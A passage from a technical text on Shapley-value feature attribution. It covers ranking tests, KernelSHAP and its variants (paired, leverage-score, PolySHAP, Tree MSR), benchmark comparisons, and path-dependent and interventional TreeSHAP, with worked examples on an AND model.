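Users often care more about which feature ranks first than about the exact attributions. Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor way to test the ranking, and the right calculation depends on how the program drew its orderings. If it drew separate orderings for each feature, the variance of the difference between two attributions is the sum of their variances. If the features share orderings, the standard error should be computed from the difference between the two contributions in each ordering. Suppose $x_1$ leads $x_2$ by 0.58 to 0.42 after 100 shared orderings of the AND model. The formula for separate orderings puts the lead at 2.3 standard errors, which looks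 significant. The correct figure is 1.6, because every ordering that raises one attribution lowers the other.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests for rankings that account for the fact that the data also determined which feature came first. The procedure compares the top feature with all those below it, then does the same for the second, and stops at the first rank that it cannot confirm. For a close runner-up with separate sampling, the number of samples needed per feature is roughly

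$$m'=\left(\frac{1.96}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

at the 5% level. Two features with attributions of 0.30 and 0.25, whose contributions both have a standard deviation of 0.5, need about 770 samples each. Halving the gap quadruples the number.

Goldwasser and Hooker applied the procedure to 30 inputs from each of five datasets, running each estimator 50 times per input. The proportion of runs with a wrongly confirmed ranking never exceeded the chosen error rate. On the German credit dataset, however, the procedure could not confirm even the top feature at the 5% level for more than a quarter of the inputs.

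Goldwasser and Hooker warn that adding orderings and retesting an unsettled ranking until the result is significant raises the rate of false findings, since every repetition is another chance to be wrong. One alternative they offer is a sequential test, which remains valid however often it is checked but generally needs more samples. The other is to discard the samples for the two features and draw a new set of the size that the formula predicts. Neither method can rank two features whose true Shapley values are equal, as in the AND model, so a program needs a maximum number of samples after which it reports the order as undecided.

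## KernelSHAP: Shapley values by weighted regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in their SHAP paper, uses every model output to estimate every feature's attribution, whereas permutation sampling uses each output for at most two features. KernelSHAP evaluates $v$ for a sample of coalitions, fits a linear model to the results and returns the coefficients as attributions. In benchmarks it usually has smaller errors than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations, but it can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model does not use.

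### The regression

The linear model is an additive surrogate for $v$:

$$g(S)=\beta_0+\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i .$$

It predicts the output for a coalition by adding a fixed amount for each feature present. If features interact, no such model matches $v$ everywhere, so the coefficients depend on how much weight the fit gives to each coalition. An earlier explanation method, LIME, also fits a linear model to outputs with some features removed, but chooses the weights heuristically. Lundberg and Lee showed that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the weights are

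$$\mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

This function is the Shapley kernel. It gives the largest weights to coalitions with one feature present, which show the effect of that feature alone, and to those with one feature absent, which show the effect of removing it from the full set. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.05 and a coalition of ten has a weight of about 0.000001.

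For the empty and full coalitions, the denominator is zero, so the weight is infinite and the surrogate must match $v$ exactly. Software imposes this as two constraints, $\beta_0=v(\varnothing)$ and the completeness condition $\sum_i\beta_i=\Delta$, where $\Delta=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.

KernelSHAP draws $m$ of the other coalitions with probability proportional to $\mu(S)$. Since the sampling already reflects the weights, every drawn coalition counts equally in the fit. Let $z_k$ be a column of zeros and ones that marks the features present in the $k$-th coalition, and define

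$$\hat A=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m z_kz_k^{\top},\qquad \hat b=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m z_k\bigl(v(z_k)-v(\varnothing)\bigr).$$

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, give the solution of the constrained least-squares problem as

$$\hat\beta=\hat A^{-1}\Bigl(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-\Delta}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\Bigr).$$

Without the constraint, the solution would be $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$. The other term adjusts the coefficients so that they sum to $\Delta$.

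### Why all coalitions together give the exact values

If the regression includes every coalition with its weight $\mu(S)$, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values, even when the surrogate fits $v$ badly. To see why, compare two features $i$ and $j$. At the minimum, the weighted sum of the residuals $v(S)-g(S)$ over the coalitions that contain a feature is the same for every feature. Subtracting the sum for $j$ from the sum for $i$ cancels all coalitions that contain both features or neither. Each remaining coalition consists of a set $T$ of other features plus either $i$ or $j$, which gives

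$$\beta_i-\beta_j=\frac{\sum_T\mu(T\cup\{i\})\,\bigl[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\bigr]}{\sum_T\mu(T\cup\{i\})} .$$

The difference between the coefficients of $i$ and $j$ is thus a weighted average of comparisons between adding $i$ and adding $j$ to the same set $T$. Subtracting the Shapley value of $j$ from that of $i$ gives an average of the same comparisons, with weights $|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!/(n-1)!$. These weights are proportional to $\mu(T\cup\{i\})$, so the two averages are equal. Since the coefficients and the Shapley values have the same differences and the same total, they are identical.

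The argument requires complete sets of comparisons. In a random sample, $T\cup\{i\}$ may be present without $T\cup\{j\}$, and coalitions that contain both features or neither no longer cancel.

### Which axioms survive sampling

For the earlier AND model with an unused third feature, the exact attributions at input (1,1,1) with baseline (0,0,0) are (0.5, 0.5, 0). With three features, there are six coalitions besides the empty and full ones, and the kernel weights them equally.

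Suppose the program evaluates {1}, {2} and {1,2}. The outputs are 0, 0 and 1, so the squared errors are $\beta_1^2$, $\beta_2^2$ and $(1-\beta_1-\beta_2)^2$. The attributions must sum to 1, so the last error is $\beta_3^2$. The regression minimises $\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2+\beta_3^2$ under this constraint, which gives each feature an attribution of 1/3. Feature 3 is in none of the three coalitions, so $\hat A$ has no inverse, but substituting $\beta_3=1-\beta_1-\beta_2$ gives a unique solution. The table shows the results for this and other samples.

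| Coalitions evaluated | Attributions of $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {1,2} | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| {2,3}, {1,3}, {3} | (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| {1}, {2}, {2,3} | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| {1}, {2,3}, {2}, {1,3} | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| All six | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |

Every row sums to exactly 1, so the completeness gap is zero however inaccurate the attributions are. The gap is therefore useless for judging whether KernelSHAP has evaluated enough coalitions.

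The null-feature axiom fails in the first three rows. Permutation sampling avoids this because it compares the same coalition with and without the unused feature and finds no change. KernelSHAP makes no such comparison, so the unused feature receives whatever the sample leaves unexplained. Symmetry also fails in the third row, where the two features that the model treats identically receive 1/2 and 0.

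These errors shrink as the sample grows. With 100 independent draws, the standard deviation is about 0.04 for the unused feature and 0.065 for each used feature. Permutation sampling with 100 evaluations has a similar standard deviation of 0.07 for the used features, but its estimate for the unused feature is always exactly zero.

Linearity and implementation invariance hold exactly if the program uses the same coalitions for every model, because $\hat\beta$ is then a fixed linear function of the outputs. It is no longer such a function if the program adds a penalty to the regression. Covert and Lee note that the shap library's implementation allows an $\ell_1$ penalty, which favours solutions with many attributions of exactly zero. Which attributions become zero depends on the outputs, so the attributions for a sum of two models need not be the sum of their attributions. A penalty can remove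 spurious credit, but it can also remove small genuine effects, so users should check this setting before comparing results. Adding the penalty directly to the constrained problem in the first row of the table changes nothing, because the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute attributions, which is already as small as the constraint allows.

### Bias and variance

Solving a regression on sampled coalitions can introduce a bias. The averages $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ are unbiased, but $\hat\beta$ depends on $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$, and the mean of such a product generally differs from the product of the means. Mayer and Wüthrich add a technical objection to calling KernelSHAP unbiased. Any finite sample may contain too few different coalitions for a unique solution, so the estimator's expected value is not well defined.

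Covert and Lee constructed an unbiased variant. The exact matrix $A$, the expected value of $\hat A$, does not depend on the model. Its diagonal entries are all 1/2, and its other entries depend only on $n$. The variant uses this exact matrix and estimates only

$$\bar b=\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m z_k\,v(z_k)-\tfrac12\,v(\varnothing)\mathbf 1 .$$

The result is linear in $\bar b$, which is unbiased, so the attributions are too. Completeness still holds, because the variant keeps the constraint.

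The unbiased variant is much noisier. For the sample {1}, {2}, {1,2} it returns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). If we add 10 to every model output, the exact Shapley values stay the same, but the variant returns (7.3, 7.3, −13.7). In this sample, features 1 and 2 are each present in two of the three coalitions and feature 3 in none, whereas the exact matrix corresponds to each feature being present half the time. The formula attributes the effect of this imbalance to the features, and larger outputs magnify the error. In ordinary KernelSHAP, the same imbalance affects $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ together and largely cancels. For an additive model it cancels completely, and the estimate is exact once the sample determines a unique solution.

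According to Liu and colleagues, ordinary KernelSHAP only has to average out the part of $v$ that an additive surrogate misses, whereas the unbiased variant uses no surrogate and has to average out all of $v$.

Covert and Lee measured both parts of the error for 100 predictions from each of three datasets, running each estimator 100 times with 256 samples. The table gives the total variance over all features, averaged over the predictions.

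| Dataset | KernelSHAP | Unbiased variant |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.0007 | 0.0208 |
| Bank marketing | 0.0006 | 0.0125 |
| German credit | 0.0002 | 0.2561 |

KernelSHAP's squared bias was zero to four decimal places on all three datasets. The variant's true bias is zero, but its measured squared bias was as high as 0.0026 because the average of 100 runs still has a hundredth of a single run's variance of 0.2561. In practice, KernelSHAP's error is therefore almost entirely variance, and removing the bias is not worthwhile.

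### When to stop

The standard errors in the previous section came from the recorded contributions of each feature. KernelSHAP records no contributions, so it needs another way to measure its own variance. Covert and Lee split the coalitions into batches of $m_0$ and solve a separate regression for each batch as well as the overall one. If the variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, then

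$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_m)\approx\frac{m_0}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_{m_0}),$$

where the variance on the right comes from the scatter between batches. This requires no extra model evaluations.

Their algorithm stops when the largest standard deviation among the features is less than a fraction $t$, for example 0.01, of the difference between the largest and smallest attributions. It can also forecast the total number of samples. If $\sigma_i/\sqrt m$ is the standard deviation for feature $i$ after $m$ samples, the forecast is

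$$\hat M=\frac1{t^2}\left(\frac{\max_i\sigma_i}{\max_i\hat\beta_i-\min_i\hat\beta_i}\right)^2 .$$

In tests the forecasts were somewhat too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated.

The rule measures error relative to the range of the attributions, not to each attribution, so with $t=0.01$ the estimate for a feature whose attribution is 1% of the range could have the wrong sign. Independent draws can also be very wasteful for small models. For the AND model, the rule requires about 16,700 draws, although evaluating each of the six coalitions once gives the exact answer.

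Covert and Lee observed in experiments that KernelSHAP's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that, in large samples, the errors are approximately normal and their variance shrinks at this rate. They also derived a formula for the standard errors that uses the residuals of a single regression, so batches are not strictly necessary. In an example with four features, the theoretical standard deviations closely matched the spread across 1,000 runs, even with only 256 draws.

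### Why pairing each coalition with its complement helps

The fourth row of the table for the AND model is exact because it consists of complementary pairs, {1} with {2,3} and {2} with {1,3}. Covert and Lee proposed this paired sampling for KernelSHAP and compared how many samples each estimator needed to reach the same mean squared error. The table gives these sample counts relative to paired KernelSHAP, based on 100 predictions per dataset.

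| Dataset | Paired KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP | Paired unbiased variant | Unbiased variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 1 | 12.7 | 129 | 381 |
| Bank marketing | 1 | 7.4 | 91 | 176 |
| German credit | 1 | 13.7 | 422 | 17,437 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 1 | 2.5 | 40 | 90 |

A short calculation shows where the improvement comes from. Let $\bar S$ be the complement of $S$. The surrogate's attributions for $S$ and $\bar S$ must sum to $\Delta$, so the two squared errors depend on a single unknown, the total attribution of the features in $S$. The best value for this total, considering only this pair, is

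$$u(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(\varnothing)+v(N)-v(\bar S)\bigr].$$

This is the average of what the features in $S$ add when they join first and what they add when they join last. Paired KernelSHAP is therefore a regression on $u$ instead of $v$.

Suppose $v$ contains an interaction that adds $c$ when features $i$ and $j$ are both present. We can rewrite it as $c/2$ if $i$ is present, plus $c/2$ if $j$ is present, minus $c/2$ if exactly one is present. If exactly one is present in $S$, exactly one is also present in $\bar S$, so the last term cancels in $v(S)-v(\bar S)$. The remaining terms in $u$ are additive and give each feature its correct Shapley share.

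If no interaction involves more than two features, $u$ is therefore exactly additive. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP then returns the exact Shapley values once the pairs determine a unique solution, which takes at least $n-1$ pairs. With 20 features, the minimum is 38 evaluations besides the empty and full coalitions, the same as for one ordering and its reverse.

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) proved a more general result that applies to every value function. Suppose we add an interaction coefficient to the surrogate for each pair of features, fit it to complementary pairs of coalitions, and split each interaction coefficient equally between its two features. If this larger regression has a unique solution, the attributions equal those of paired KernelSHAP. With 20 features, the larger regression has 210 coefficients and needs at least about as many evaluations,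 while paired KernelSHAP gets the same attributions from a regression with 20 coefficients.

Interactions of three or more features can still cause large errors. The models $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2$ both output 0 on the coalitions {1}, {2,3}, {2} and {1,3}, and 1 on the full coalition. If KernelSHAP samples only these coalitions, it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0) for both models, although the correct values for $x_1x_2x_3$ are 1/3 for each feature.

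The null-feature axiom can also fail. If we add an unused fourth feature to the three-way product and evaluate {1}, {2} and {3} with their complements, each of these three features gets 0.5, so the unused one must get −0.5 to make the total 1. Adding the pair {4} and {1,2,3} changes its attribution to −0.125, and it reaches zero only when the remaining three pairs are also added.

Mayer and Wüthrich give another example of credit moving between unrelated features. For their five-feature value function from the previous section, paired KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs gave the first feature −0.8593. The exact value is −0.8153, which permutation sampling gives from a single ordering and its reverse. But paired KernelSHAP was more accurate than permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations when they tested a ten-feature value function with high-order interactions.

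Pairing does not help when $v(S)+v(\bar S)$ is the same for every coalition, because the first evaluation then determines the second. An example is the model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its three features are on, for which reversed orderings did not help either.

### Choosing which coalitions to evaluate

KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to their regression weights, but sampling them by leverage score is more efficient. A leverage score measures how strongly a single row of data can influence a regression. Fumagalli and colleagues report a result by Musco and Witter that the leverage score of a coalition $S$ is $1/\binom{n}{|S|}$. The Shapley kernel contains the same factor divided by $|S|(n-|S|)$. The leverage score lacks this divisor because medium-sized coalitions separate more pairs of features, which makes them more informative by exactly $|S|(n-|S|)$.

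The scores of all coalitions of a given size sum to 1, so LeverageSHAP, Musco and Witter's method, chooses a size uniformly from 1 to $n-1$ and then a random coalition of that size. It weights each coalition by $\mu(S)$ divided by its sampling probability so that the regression still estimates the Shapley values. With 20 features, KernelSHAP draws about 30% of its samples from coalitions of size 1 or 19 and 3% from those of size 10, compared with about 11% and 5% for LeverageSHAP.

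Musco and Witter also proved a guarantee. Let $L(\beta)$ be the weighted squared error of the surrogate over all coalitions, including those that the program never evaluates. The exact Shapley values $\phi$ minimise $L$ among attributions with the correct total. If the number of sampled coalitions is at least of the order of

$$n\log\frac n\delta+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta},$$

then $L(\hat\beta)\le(1+\varepsilon)L(\phi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The result holds with or without pairing.

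This is a statement about the fit, but it also limits the error in the attributions. Among attributions with the correct total, $L(\hat\beta)-L(\phi)$ equals $\frac{n-1}{n}\lVert\hat\beta-\phi\rVert^2$, so the guarantee implies

$$\lVert\hat\beta-\phi\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\,\frac{n}{n-1}\,L(\phi).$$

For the AND model with the unused feature, $L(\phi)=1/3$, so $\varepsilon=0.01$ limits the distance between the estimated and exact attributions to 0.07. For an additive model, $L(\phi)=0$ and the estimate is exact. Strong interactions weaken the bound. It also allows an unused feature to receive some credit, and it gives only the order of magnitude of the sample size, so a program cannot use it to decide when to stop sampling.

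Sampling without replacement improves KernelSHAP further. With 20 features and 2,048 independent draws, KernelSHAP draws the 40 coalitions of size 1 or 19 about 600 times in total, or about 15 times each. If the value function is deterministic, a coalition's value is the same each time, so the repeats add no information. They also make the weights uneven, because some coalitions appear more often than others by chance. Mayer and Wüthrich's example with five features has only 15 complementary pairs, and 100 random draws probably included all of them. Using each pair once with its correct weight would have given the exact answer.

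*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes a procedure that fixes the number of different coalitions to draw at each size. If a size has fewer coalitions than its share of the budget, the procedure evaluates all of them and gives the remainder to other sizes. For example, if there are 16 features and a budget of 640 evaluations is divided equally among the 15 sizes, each size would get about 43. Sizes 1 and 15 have only 16 coalitions each, so the procedure evaluates all 32 of these and raises the share of every other size to about 47. Sizes it covers completely add no sampling error, and the estimate becomes exact when the budget covers every coalition.

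### Replacing the additive surrogate

The error of all these estimators depends on how much of $v$ the surrogate misses, so a more flexible surrogate should reduce it. Fumagalli and colleagues' method, PolySHAP, adds interaction terms to the regression. Each term has a coefficient $\beta_T$ that counts only if every feature in the group $T$ is present. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each interaction equally among its members:

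$$\hat\phi_i=\hat\beta_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\hat\beta_T}{|T|} .$$

They proved that this gives the exact Shapley values when the regression includes all coalitions, whichever interactions the user chooses to model.

Paired KernelSHAP already accounts for interactions between two features, so PolySHAP improves on it only when it includes interactions among three or more. For a model with 20 features, a surrogate with all interactions of up to three features has 1,350 coefficients. For 101 features it has 171,801, and fitting it takes at least about as many evaluations as there are coefficients.

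Fumagalli and colleagues tested PolySHAP on 15 models and datasets with 8 to 101 features, explaining 30 predictions for each with up to 20,000 evaluations. With complementary pairs, adding three-way interactions gave the lowest errors on five of the tabular datasets, with 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget allowed only a small selection of these interactions, and the improvement was modest.

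Witter and colleagues use boosted decision trees as the surrogate instead. The trees take a list of present features as input and learn to predict $v$. Exact Shapley values are cheap to compute for trees, so, as in EASE, the program samples only to estimate those of the remainder $v-h$, where $h$ is the surrogate. The method, Tree MSR, works as follows:

1. Evaluate $v$ for $m$ coalitions and divide them into ten parts.
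2. For each part, train a surrogate on the other nine and compute its Shapley values.
3. Estimate the Shapley values of $v-h$ from the part that the surrogate has not seen, and add them.
4. Average the ten results.

Separating the data in this way makes the estimate unbiased. If the program uses the same coalitions to train and correct the surrogate, the trees have already been fitted to those outputs, so the measured errors and the correction are too small. Witter and colleagues found that reusing the coalitions typically made the estimate's error 1.8 times as large, but the program ran 2.6 to 9.9 times faster because it trained one surrogate instead of ten. With an additive surrogate for Shapley values, reusing the coalitions makes the correction exactly zero, and the method reduces to LeverageSHAP.

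If Tree MSR includes the true outputs of the empty and full coalitions, it satisfies completeness exactly, because the corrections from all other coalitions sum to zero across features. It does not guarantee the null-feature axiom, because the trees may split on an unused feature by chance, and the correction removes the resulting credit only on average.

### How the estimators compare

Witter and colleagues compared these estimators on eight datasets, using 40 evaluations per feature and replacing absent features with values from a single baseline input. The error is the squared distance between the estimated and exact attributions, divided by the squared length of the exact attributions. The table gives the mean error over at least ten runs, in millionths, so an entry of 100 corresponds to a distance of 1% of the length of the exact attributions.

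| Dataset | Features | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | LeverageSHAP | Tree MSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 480 | 4,260 | 1,570 | 543 | 17.4 |
| Forest fires | 13 | 520 | 233 | 69.5 | 78.7 | 29.4 |
| Real estate | 15 | 600 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.020 |
| Bike sharing | 16 | 640 | 5,870 | 2,810 | 1,910 | 620 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 1,200 | 1,070 | 2,300 | 973 | 314 |
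| Independent | 60 | 2,400 | 274 | 150 | 78.9 | 70.6 |
| NHANES | 79 | 3,160 | 26.7 | 13.1 | 9.29 | 0.033 |
| Communities | 101 | 4,040 | 103 | 91.5 | 64.5 | 25.8 |
| Mean | | | 1,480 | 876 | 457 | 135 |

On average, Tree MSR's squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than LeverageSHAP's. The ratios are smaller when the errors are expressed as distances. The means correspond to distances of about 3.8% for permutation sampling, 3.0% for KernelSHAP, 2.1% for LeverageSHAP and 1.2% for Tree MSR. The Adult and bike sharing datasets account for most of the mean error of the first three methods.

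Errors differed much more between datasets than between methods. On the real estate data every method had a negligible error, while on the bike sharing data even the best had a typical distance of 2.5%. KernelSHAP's advantage over permutation sampling did not hold on the breast cancer data, where it was less accurate. LeverageSHAP had a lower error than KernelSHAP on every dataset except forest fires.

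The experiments on the four datasets with 30 or more features used random forests, because exact Shapley values are computable for trees even with many features. This choice may favour Tree MSR, whose surrogate also consists of trees. Fumagalli and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, where the method performed poorly on a synthetic non-tree problem with 60 features. But the experiments on the four smaller datasets used neural networks, and Tree MSR had the lowest error on three of them.

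Which method is more accurate also depends on the evaluation budget. With few evaluations, the trees cannot learn $v$ well, and Witter and colleagues acknowledge that KernelSHAP is more accurate. With more than 40 evaluations per feature, Tree MSR's advantage over LeverageSHAP generally grew, because more data keeps improving the trees but cannot make an additive surrogate fit interactions.

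## TreeSHAP: fast algorithms for decision trees

KernelSHAP and permutation sampling use only a model's outputs, so they have to estimate Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. A decision tree has explicit rules, which an algorithm can use to add up a feature's contributions to every coalition without evaluating each one separately. TreeSHAP refers to two such algorithms. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) introduced the first, now called path-dependent TreeSHAP, in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. Lundberg and a larger group of coauthors added the interventional version in 2020. Neither version has any error from sampling coalitions, but they use different value functions. The path-dependent version's value function depends on how a tree arranges its splits as well as on what the tree computes.

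### Why trees allow polynomial time

Each split in a decision tree tests one feature, such as whether income is below 40,000, and the matching branches lead to a leaf, which holds the output. Random forests average the outputs of many trees, while boosted ensembles, such as those built with the XGBoost library, add them. Because Shapley values are linear in the model, an ensemble's attributions are the average or sum of its trees' attributions, so the algorithm can process one tree at a time. The trees in a boosted classifier usually add up to the log-odds of a class, so the attributions are in log-odds rather than probabilities.

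Linearity also lets us compute Shapley values for each leaf of a single tree separately and add them up. A leaf with value $c$ adds $c$ to the output if the input meets every condition on the path from the root to that leaf, and adds 0 otherwise. A path with $D$ splits involves at most $D$ features, and all other features have a Shapley value of 0 for that leaf. With 100 features and trees of depth 10, this reduces the number of coalitions to consider from $2^{100}$ to at most 1,024 per leaf.

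The rest of the saving comes from each leaf's value function being a product with one factor per feature. Expanding brackets sums these products over all coalitions of a given size at once, so the work per leaf grows with $D^2$ instead of $2^D$.

### The path-dependent algorithm

Lundberg and colleagues defined their value function using the number of training rows that reached each node, which a trained tree already stores. To compute $v(S)$, they start at the root. If a split uses a present feature, they follow the branch that the input takes. If it uses an absent feature, they follow both branches and weight each by the share of the node's training rows that took it. $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the values of the leaves reached.

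Take the AND model with 100 training rows in the same proportions as before: 40 rows of (1,1), 10 of (1,0), 20 of (0,1) and 30 of (0,0). Tree A splits on $x_1$ first. The 50 rows with $x_1=0$ go to a leaf with value 0. The other 50 reach a split on $x_2$, which sends 10 to a leaf with value 0 and 40 to a leaf with value 1. For the input (1,1), the four coalitions have these values:

- $v(\varnothing)=0.5\times0.8=0.4$, since both features are absent and the weights multiply.
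- $v(\{1\})=0.8$, the share of rows at the second split that have $x_2=1$.
- $v(\{2\})=0.5$, the share of all rows that take the branch $x_1=1$.
- $v(\{1,2\})=1$.

Averaging each feature's contributions over the two orderings gives (0.45, 0.15).

Applying this rule to every coalition separately would still take exponential time. The fast algorithm handles them together. For a feature $j$ on the path to a leaf, let $o_j$ be 1 if the input meets all the path's conditions on $j$, and 0 otherwise. Let $z_j$ be the share of training rows that take the path's branch at a split on $j$, or the product of these shares if the path splits on $j$ more than once. The leaf's value function is then

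$$v_{\text{leaf}}(S)=c\prod_{j\in S}o_j\prod_{j\notin S}z_j ,$$

where both products run over the $d$ different features on the path. Adding feature $i$ replaces $z_i$ with $o_i$, so its Shapley value for this leaf is

$$\phi_i=c\,(o_i-z_i)\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\frac{s!\,(d-s-1)!}{d!}\,E_s .$$

Here $E_s$ is the sum of the remaining products over all coalitions of $s$ other features. It equals the coefficient of $y^s$ in $\prod_{j\ne i}(z_j+o_jy)$. The algorithm computes these coefficients as it moves through the tree:

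1. It carries a list down from the root, with one number for each coalition size. At each split on a new feature $j$, it multiplies the polynomial by $z_j+o_jy$ and updates the list.
2. If the path has already split on that feature, it divides out the old factor before multiplying by the combined one.
3. At a leaf, it divides out the factor of each feature in turn to get $E_s$ for the others, and adds the result to that feature's attribution.

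The list keeps coalition sizes separate because the Shapley formula weights them differently. Dividing out one factor takes about $D$ steps, and each leaf requires this for up to $D$ features. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, the total running time is therefore $O(TLD^2)$.

In tree A, only the leaf with value 1 contributes to the Shapley values. Its factors are $o_1=o_2=1$, $z_1=0.5$ and $z_2=0.8$. The formula gives $\phi_1=0.5\times(\tfrac12\times0.8+\tfrac12\times1)=0.45$ and $\phi_2=0.2\times(\tfrac12\times0.5+\tfrac12\times1)=0.15$, as before.

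Lundberg and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction from a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) applied the approach to a mortality risk model with 79 features and 6,765 trees of depth at most 4. For that model, $TLD^2$ is about 1.7 million, while the number of coalitions of 79 features is about $6\times10^{23}$.

That paper calls the method exact, which is true for the value function defined by the branch weights, but this function only approximates the conditional value function that defines SHAP values. In tree A, $v(\{1\})=0.8$ is the correct conditional expectation, but $v(\{2\})$ should be 0.667, because two thirds of the rows with $x_2=1$ also have $x_1=1$. The algorithm reaches the split on $x_1$ first and gives each branch half the weight regardless of $x_2$.

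### The interventional algorithm

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal Shapley values by explaining the input $x$ relative to one background row $z$ at a time and averaging the results over the background sample. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives a proof of the algorithm, which was originally published without one.

At each split, the algorithm compares the branches that $x$ and $z$ take:

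- If both take the same branch, it follows that branch, because the split's outcome is the same whether the feature is present or absent.
- If they take different branches and the path has not yet separated them on this feature, it explores both. The branch of $x$ requires the feature to be present, so the feature joins a set $P$. The branch of $z$ requires it to be absent, so there it joins a set $Q$.
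- If they take different branches and the feature is already in $P$ or $Q$, it follows the branch of $x$ or $z$ respectively, since a feature cannot be both present and absent.

Each leaf that the algorithm reaches then acts as an AND function, because it contributes its value $c$ only when every feature in $P$ is present and every feature in $Q$ is absent. Let $p$ and $q$ be the sizes of these sets. Among coalitions of the features in $P$ and $Q$, only $P$ itself gives a nonzero value, so the Shapley sum for each feature has a single nonzero term:

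$$\phi_i=c\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\ \text{ for } i\in P,\qquad \phi_i=-c\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}\ \text{ for } i\in Q .$$

If a leaf has value 6, one feature in $P$ and two in $Q$, the feature in $P$ gets 2 and each feature in $Q$ gets −1. These sum to zero because neither $x$ nor $z$ reaches the leaf. Only leaves that $x$ or $z$ reaches add to the total, so the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(z)$.

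In the AND model with the background row (1,0), for example, $x$ and $z$ separate only at the split on $x_2$, so $P$ contains only $x_2$, which gets the full credit of 1. Averaging over all 100 rows again gives (0.35, 0.25).

Laberge and Pequignot note that an optimised implementation takes time proportional to the number of nodes for each background row. The running time for $B$ rows is therefore $O(TLB)$, which grows with the number of rows but no longer includes depth as a separate factor.

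### The same function with two rankings

Tree B also computes the AND function but splits on $x_2$ first. That split sends 40 rows to a leaf with value 0 and 60 to a split on $x_1$, which sends 20 to a leaf with value 0 and 40 to a leaf with value 1. The table compares the two trees at the input (1,1).

| Method | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $(\phi_1,\phi_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.8 | 0.5 | (0.45, 0.15) |
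| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.6 | 0.667 | (0.267, 0.333) |
| Interventional, either tree | 0.6 | 0.5 | (0.35, 0.25) |
| Exact conditional | 0.8 | 0.667 | (0.367, 0.233) |

The two trees give the same output for every input, and the attributions always sum to 0.6. But the path-dependent algorithm attributes three times as much to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ in tree A, and more to $x_2$ than to $x_1$ in tree B. In this example, the algorithm uses the conditional expectation for the feature at the top split and the marginal expectation for the feature below it. A forest that averages the two trees also computes the AND function, but its path-dependent attributions, (0.358, 0.242), differ from those of either tree.

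Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP partly because of a similar problem in Saabas's earlier method. That method credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. Their example is a tree that outputs 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with equally many patients in each of the four groups. A second tree adds 10 whenever the patient has a cough, and splits first on cough instead of fever. For a patient with both symptoms, the Saabas method gives cough 40 in the first tree but only 25 in the second, although cough matters more in the second. TreeSHAP averages over feature orderings and gives cough 30 in the first tree and 35 in the second. The symptoms are independent in this example, so the branch weights cause no error, but when features are correlated, the order of the splits affects the weights.

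Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that path-dependent TreeSHAP violates implementation invariance, meaning that it can give different attributions for two trees that compute the same function. In their example, both trees output 2.03 in the bottom half of a square, 1 in the top left quarter and 2 in the top right, but one splits first on the vertical coordinate $x_2$ and the other on the horizontal coordinate $x_1$. For any input in the top left quarter, which holds 27% of the data, their figures imply path-dependent attributions for $(x_1,x_2)$ of (−0.490, −0.250) in the first tree and (−0.287, −0.453) in the second. The marginal attributions are (−0.395, −0.345) in both.

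Because training produces only one tree, Filom and colleagues chose the numbers so that the two trees would be almost equally good choices for a training algorithm. The variance that remains after the first split is about 0.160 for one and 0.158 for the other, so a slightly different training sample could reverse the choice. They point out that lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, so a change in ranking can change the reasons an applicant is given.

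The signs of path-dependent TreeSHAP attributions can even depend on which feature the tree splits on first. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) constructs a model that outputs 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. Both features are low in 20% of the data, both are high in 60%, and each mixed case makes up 10%. For an input with two low values, the exact marginal attributions are (1.5, 1.5). Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives (4.25, −1.25) if the tree splits on the first feature at the root and (−1.25, 4.25) if it splits on the second.

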